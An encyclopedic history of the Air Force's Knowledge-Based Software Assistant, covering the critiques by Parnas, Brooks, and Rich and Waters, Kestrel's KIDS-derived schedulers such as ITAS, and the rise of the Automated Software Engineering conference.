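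The Air Force did not develop the KBSA into the full system planned in 1983. Work on the Advanced Development Model stopped in July 1997, and Boehm's evaluation ran until August 1998, but exactly when the Air Force decided to end the funding is unclear. Neither Faris and colleagues nor Boehm and colleagues gave a reason for the decision. Boehm and colleagues were surprised that the Defense Department was reducing its overall investment in software technology despite repeated advice not to, and these cuts may be part of the explanation.

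## How sceptics, formal methods researchers and software engineers judge it

Two well-known attacks on ideas like the KBSA's appeared in 1985 and 1986, when RADC's contractors had barely started work, but neither mentions the KBSA.

### Parnas and Brooks

David Parnas had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for a defense against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), the eight short essays he submitted with his letter, argued that nobody could build software for the system that people would have reason to trust, and that automatic programming would not help. Parnas wrote that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. The oldest paper he knew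 on the subject, from the 1940s, proposed what is now called an assembler, which saved programmers from punching holes in paper tape.

Parnas argued that writing a specification that describes an algorithm is programming. When a specification does not describe an algorithm, he wrote, the program that a machine produces from it is usually "woefully inefficient". He did not believe that generating programs from such specifications would become practical for systems with limited computing power and strict deadlines. He added that people make mistakes in these specifications just as they do in algorithms.

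Parnas was not against formal specifications. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to build a second version of a real-time program, using exact requirements documents and a formal specification for every module. They expected this to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Parnas reported that people could write such documents, but that the decisions in them were often hard to make "until we can play with the system".

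Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, made a similar point in a form that allows some arithmetic. He called a difficulty essential if it belongs to the thing being built, such as deciding what a program should do in every case, and accidental if it comes from the means of expressing those decisions. If accidental work takes up a fraction a of all effort, removing it completely raises productivity by a factor of

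1 / (1 − a)

Eliminating accidental work can raise productivity tenfold only if that work takes up at least 90% of the time. Brooks believed that essential work already took most of the time, which would limit the gain to less than a factor of two.

Green and colleagues expected a first derivation to take a small percentage of the effort of ordinary programming. If programming is half the work of a project and derivation cuts programming effort to a twentieth, the project still takes 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 of the original effort, so productivity rises by a factor of only 1.9. This is consistent with their own 1983 forecast that most human work would eventually go into requirements.

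Brooks came closer to addressing the KBSA than Parnas did, because he cited Balzer's 1985 article as an example of people expecting the next breakthrough from automatic programming. He accepted that machines could already generate programs for sorting and for solving some differential equations. These problems can be described by a few parameters, and they have many known methods of solution and explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine how this approach could extend to ordinary software.

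His own advice partly matched the 1983 report. He wanted developers to build a prototype that performs the main functions without having to be fast, let the client try it, and then grow the system a little at a time. An executable specification is a prototype of this kind, and Green and colleagues also wanted developers to grow the specification from a small kernel.

The best reply to both critics concerns maintenance. When the air base wants weekly reports instead of monthly ones, everybody knows what to build, but the change is still expensive. It is hard to make without side effects because programmers took shortcuts for speed. Brooks attributed this kind of difficulty to the complexity of software itself, but in this case it is accidental by his own definition, and it can return with each new request as long as the program is in use. The strength of this reply depends on how many changes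 are like this one, and neither side had counted them.

### Rich's later view

Charles Rich, who wrote the 1983 report with four others, published a list of myths about automatic programming in 1988 with Richard Waters, his colleague on the Programmer's Apprentice. The list appeared in "Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects", and Rich and Waters repeated it in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992). They were attacking what they called the "cocktail party" version of the idea, in which a user writes a brief requirement and a machine that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program.

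Rich and Waters argued that no system could be fully automatic, general, and usable by people who don't program, all at once. The KBSA was conceived from the start as an assistant rather than a fully automatic system, so much of the criticism does not apply to it. Rich and Waters did not cite the 1983 report, although they discussed Gist, Refine, and the transformation systems of Balzer and Cheatham.

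Rich and Waters contradicted the report on testing. Green and colleagues, including Rich, had predicted that testing would disappear as a separate activity. Rich and Waters now expected "no reduction in the need for regression testing", which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. Users keep changing their requirements, and a program can match its new specification while no longer doing something they relied on.

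They also described a problem with transformations that the 1983 authors had only partly acknowledged. Their example is a program that reads a number in octal, or base eight. The direct way to read 132 is to multiply each digit by a power of eight:

1 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 2 = 90

Horner's rule gives the same answer without calculating any powers:

(1 × 8 + 3) × 8 + 2 = 90

A transformation can replace the direct method with Horner's rule only if the loop is written in a form that matches the transformation's pattern. If the machine has already made a sensible small improvement, such as counting the digits once before the loop instead of on every pass, the pattern no longer matches and the machine doesn't produce the better program. Many other rules could also apply at every step, so the machine needs advice on which to use, and Rich and Waters thought that programmers would often find it very difficult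 to give. They wrote that transformation systems relying on such advice "have not yet made it out of the laboratory".

One way around this is to take bigger steps, as developers did when they picked a whole method from the menu in KIDS. That menu is fairly similar to what Rich and Waters themselves preferred, a library of standard programming ideas that the person and the machine would both know by name. Within a few years, Kestrel had taken programs derived with KIDS outside the laboratory.

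### The derived schedulers

By 1996, researchers had used KIDS to derive more than 70 algorithms. Douglas Smith and his colleague Green nevertheless wrote in *Toward Practical Applications of Software Synthesis* (1996) that formal methods "need some dramatic success stories" to interest industry and government. Their case for derivation differed from that of the 1983 report, which had promised cheaper maintenance of very large systems. They now promised fast algorithms that could be plugged into existing systems, and they concentrated on scheduling, where a good program is valuable and hard to write.

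KIDS stored each general method as an algorithm theory, which lists the operations the method needs and the laws they must obey. Divide-and-conquer, for instance, needs ways to split a problem, solve the smallest cases, and combine the answers. Its main law is that combining correct answers to the parts gives a correct answer to the whole. The sorting programs quicksort and mergesort both fit this theory. Quicksort does most of its computation when it splits the list, and mergesort when it combines the sorted parts. To design a new program, KIDS looked for operations in the problem's subject area that obeyed the laws. It could then fill in the general program without anyone having to prove the method correct again.

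Kestrel's schedulers used the theory of global search to assign loads, one at a time, to trips by aircraft or ships. A partial schedule p represents all the complete schedules that extend it. Ideally, the program would check at each step whether any of these is feasible, but that would take far too long. KIDS instead derives a cheaper test, Φ, from the specification, such that

if some feasible schedule extends p, then Φ(p) is true.

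When Φ(p) is false, the program can abandon p without any risk of losing a good schedule.

KIDS also derived code that keeps track of the earliest and latest time each trip can start. Suppose a plane has two trips. The first takes ten hours, including the flight to where the second begins, and can start at any time from hour 0 to hour 6. The second must start by hour 14, so the latest start for the first moves from hour 6 to hour 4. If the program then adds a load to the first trip that will not be ready until hour 5, the earliest start becomes hour 5, which is after the latest start. The program rejects this choice immediately, even if it still has thousands of other loads to place.

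Smith, Parra and Westfold report in *Synthesis of Planning and Scheduling Software* that a derived scheduler took one to three minutes on a typical military plan with 10,000 movements of cargo and passengers. JFAST, a program the military used to estimate whether a plan was feasible, took about 2.5 hours, and a scheduler named FLOGEN took 36 hours. In the largest test they listed, the derived scheduler placed 15,119 items in 160 seconds. Smith and Parra (1993) had reported in *Transformational Approach to Transportation Scheduling* that an earlier version scheduled 15,460 movements in 71 seconds. The times therefore depended a good deal on the version and the plan.

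The comparison with other programs is rough. Kestrel did not have direct access to JFAST or FLOGEN and got the two programs' running times from a 1991 review and a retired military planner. FLOGEN ran on a mainframe and Kestrel's program on a workstation. Another military scheduler, ADANS, reportedly took as long as FLOGEN but modeled more of the problem than Kestrel's program did. Smith and his coauthors also did not compare their program with a handwritten version of the same search, so the figures do not show whether derivation saved any labor.

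The KIDS scheduling work answers part of Parnas's argument. The specification contains the conditions that a schedule must satisfy, such as every load arriving by its due date, but no method for finding such a schedule. Parnas expected a machine to produce a slow program from a specification like this. KIDS produced a very fast program, using a stored theory of search and with a developer making the main choices.

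Kestrel and the research company BBN then developed ITAS, a scheduler for Air Force planners in Honolulu who managed 26 C-130 cargo planes. After Hurricane Iniki in 1992, the planners had spent hours sketching the relief flights on two sheets of legal paper. ITAS scheduled the same flights in a few seconds on a laptop. It was the only scheduler used in an international exercise in September 1995, and Smith and colleagues reported that it was considered ready for real emergencies.

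The theory behind ITAS took months to develop and came to about 3,500 lines. KIDS turned it into roughly 3,000 lines of Refine and then into 5,200 lines of largely unreadable Lisp. Generating and compiling the code took about 90 minutes. When the planners needed something new, the developers changed the theory and the specification and generated the program again. This is how the 1983 report imagined maintenance, and the developers did it on a program that people were using. But the theory they had to write was slightly longer than the Refine code generated from it. Smith and colleagues gave no equivalent figures for their other two applications, the scheduler for large military plans and a prototype for planning maintenance shutdowns at nuclear power plants.

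KIDS also did not derive everything in ITAS. Burstein and Smith explain in *ITAS* that people designed the data structures and wrote the functions that expressed preferences, such as using the most rested crew. For efficiency, the developers built some of the 23 constraints into the search theory instead of stating them in the specification. KIDS could not treat an airport's parking spaces as a pool, so the program assigned each space individually. BBN built the user interface on a commercial database product. Any proof of correctness therefore covered only the search engine.

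In 1996 Kestrel was still building a successor, Specware, which was meant to handle the design of data structures as well. Specware connects specifications through morphisms, which translate the terms of one specification into those of another so that everything the first one states remains true. For example, a general specification of ordering might state that if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z. A morphism could translate "comes before" as "departs earlier than", and a scheduler could then use anything proved about orderings in general. Kestrel also continued to work on scheduling. *Real-Time Asset Rescheduling with Execution Monitoring and Accurate Asset Tracking* (Smith, Fitzpatrick and Westfold, 2002) reports on a project that ran from May 1997 to September 2000.

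Brooks could have accepted all of these results. Scheduling resembles the exceptions he had allowed, such as sorting, because it has well-studied solution methods and Kestrel had worked out how to apply them. But scheduling is a much harder problem than sorting. ITAS had to coordinate aircraft, air crews, ground crews and parking, and its specification kept changing as the developers learned what the planners needed.

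### From the KBSA meetings to Automated Software Engineering

The 1983 report had a documented influence on the Automated Software Engineering Conference, whose *History of ASE/KBSE/KBSA* begins with it. RADC held the first KBSA conference in 1986 for its contractors and potential military users, and opened it to everyone in 1990. It became the Knowledge-Based Software Engineering Conference in 1991. After the 1996 meeting it took its present name, which the organizers felt better reflected its expanded focus.

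The expansion was already visible in 1990, when White and Hoebel summarized a week of talks that covered testing, browsing old code, checking expert systems, and coordinating teams alongside deriving programs. One panel compared the KBSA with CASE (computer-aided software engineering), the commercial tools for drawing designs and managing projects. Balzer, another of the 1983 authors, described CASE as well engineered and made for teams. He called the KBSA "a laboratory prototype at best" and said its tools were for individuals, although the 1983 proposal was about projects with more than a hundred programmers. He still described the goal as a system in which nobody would patch source code, but thought the KBSA's practical role was to try out ideas that commercial tools might later adopt.

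Others at the meeting worried more about who would buy such a system. Penny Muncaster-Jewell of McDonnell Douglas pointed out that government contracts often did not reward productivity gains, while new technology had to be paid for up front. Sam DiNitto of RADC and Dennis Smith of the Software Engineering Institute recommended introducing small, low-risk tools instead of whole new environments. Mike DeBellis thought the KBSA was too big a leap from current practice and that small successes in maintenance or in reworking old programs might be the way forward.

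The conference kept the aim of automating parts of software development but dropped "knowledge-based" and "assistant" from its name. By 1990 its participants were already moving away from the idea that one system should control a program from requirements through maintenance. That made sense for anyone trying to sell tools, but once programmers edit the code by hand, the recorded derivation no longer describes it, and a replay would erase their changes. An organization can therefore adopt a design or testing tool gradually, but it gets the full benefit of replay only if everyone stops editing the code by hand.

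### What they disagree about

One disagreement is over whether specifications are easier to write and change than code. Rich and Waters expected the input to future systems to need careful writing, debugging and maintenance, so producing it would still feel like programming. They pointed to spreadsheets, which let people do without programmers, though complicated ones are about as hard to maintain as programs. Lewis Johnson, who worked on the ARIES prototype for requirements and specifications, told the 1990 meeting that analysts did not want to see formal languages. His group had offered them many other ways of viewing a specification, but these were never enough. The experience with ITAS suggests that a specification can be easier to change than code when the people changing it are experts who wrote the theory themselves, but it is not evidence that a specification is easier to write.

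They also disagree about whether derivations survive change. Kestrel could regenerate ITAS in 90 minutes, but even the developers of the method sometimes found it convenient to patch the code by hand. For example, some military plans are impossible to carry out because a load is due before it is available. Smith and colleagues modified one version of their program by hand to see whether a scheduler could cope by relaxing the deadlines, though this was only an experiment.

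Keeping a useful record is also difficult. In 2015, *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice Again* looked back at the project Rich had worked on and described recording the reasons for design choices as "often a burdensome and thankless task", because programmers have to stop programming to explain themselves. A derivation avoids some of this work because the machine records each command the developer gives, but the commands don't show why the developer chose them.

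The widest disagreement is over whether the method works outside narrow fields. Smith and colleagues hoped to extend it by reusing theories. They noticed that a nuclear plant's need for enough backup power has the same abstract structure as the limit on how many aircraft an airport can handle, so they developed one theory of shared resources for both. They expected this to make new schedulers quicker to build, but did not measure the time saved. Tony Wasserman, who was on the 1990 panel about commercial tools, saw a different obstacle. He thought organizations capable of using the KBSA were more mathematically sophisticated than most.

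Language models have since changed part of this argument. Rich and Waters thought that a general system for people who don't program would have to be an expert in every field, and they saw no sign that artificial intelligence was close to this. Aalto University's online course *Automated Software Engineering* still teaches their list of myths. It calls fully automated programming a myth even with language models, partly because developers learn about the customer's problem as they work on it. The course credits the models only with fixing some of the issues reported in public software projects, but they now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do this in many fields without anyone writing 3,500 lines of theory for each one. Their success counts against the old doubts about generality, but it doesn't show that the 1983 method would have scaled,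 because the models don't normally supply a derivation or a proof.
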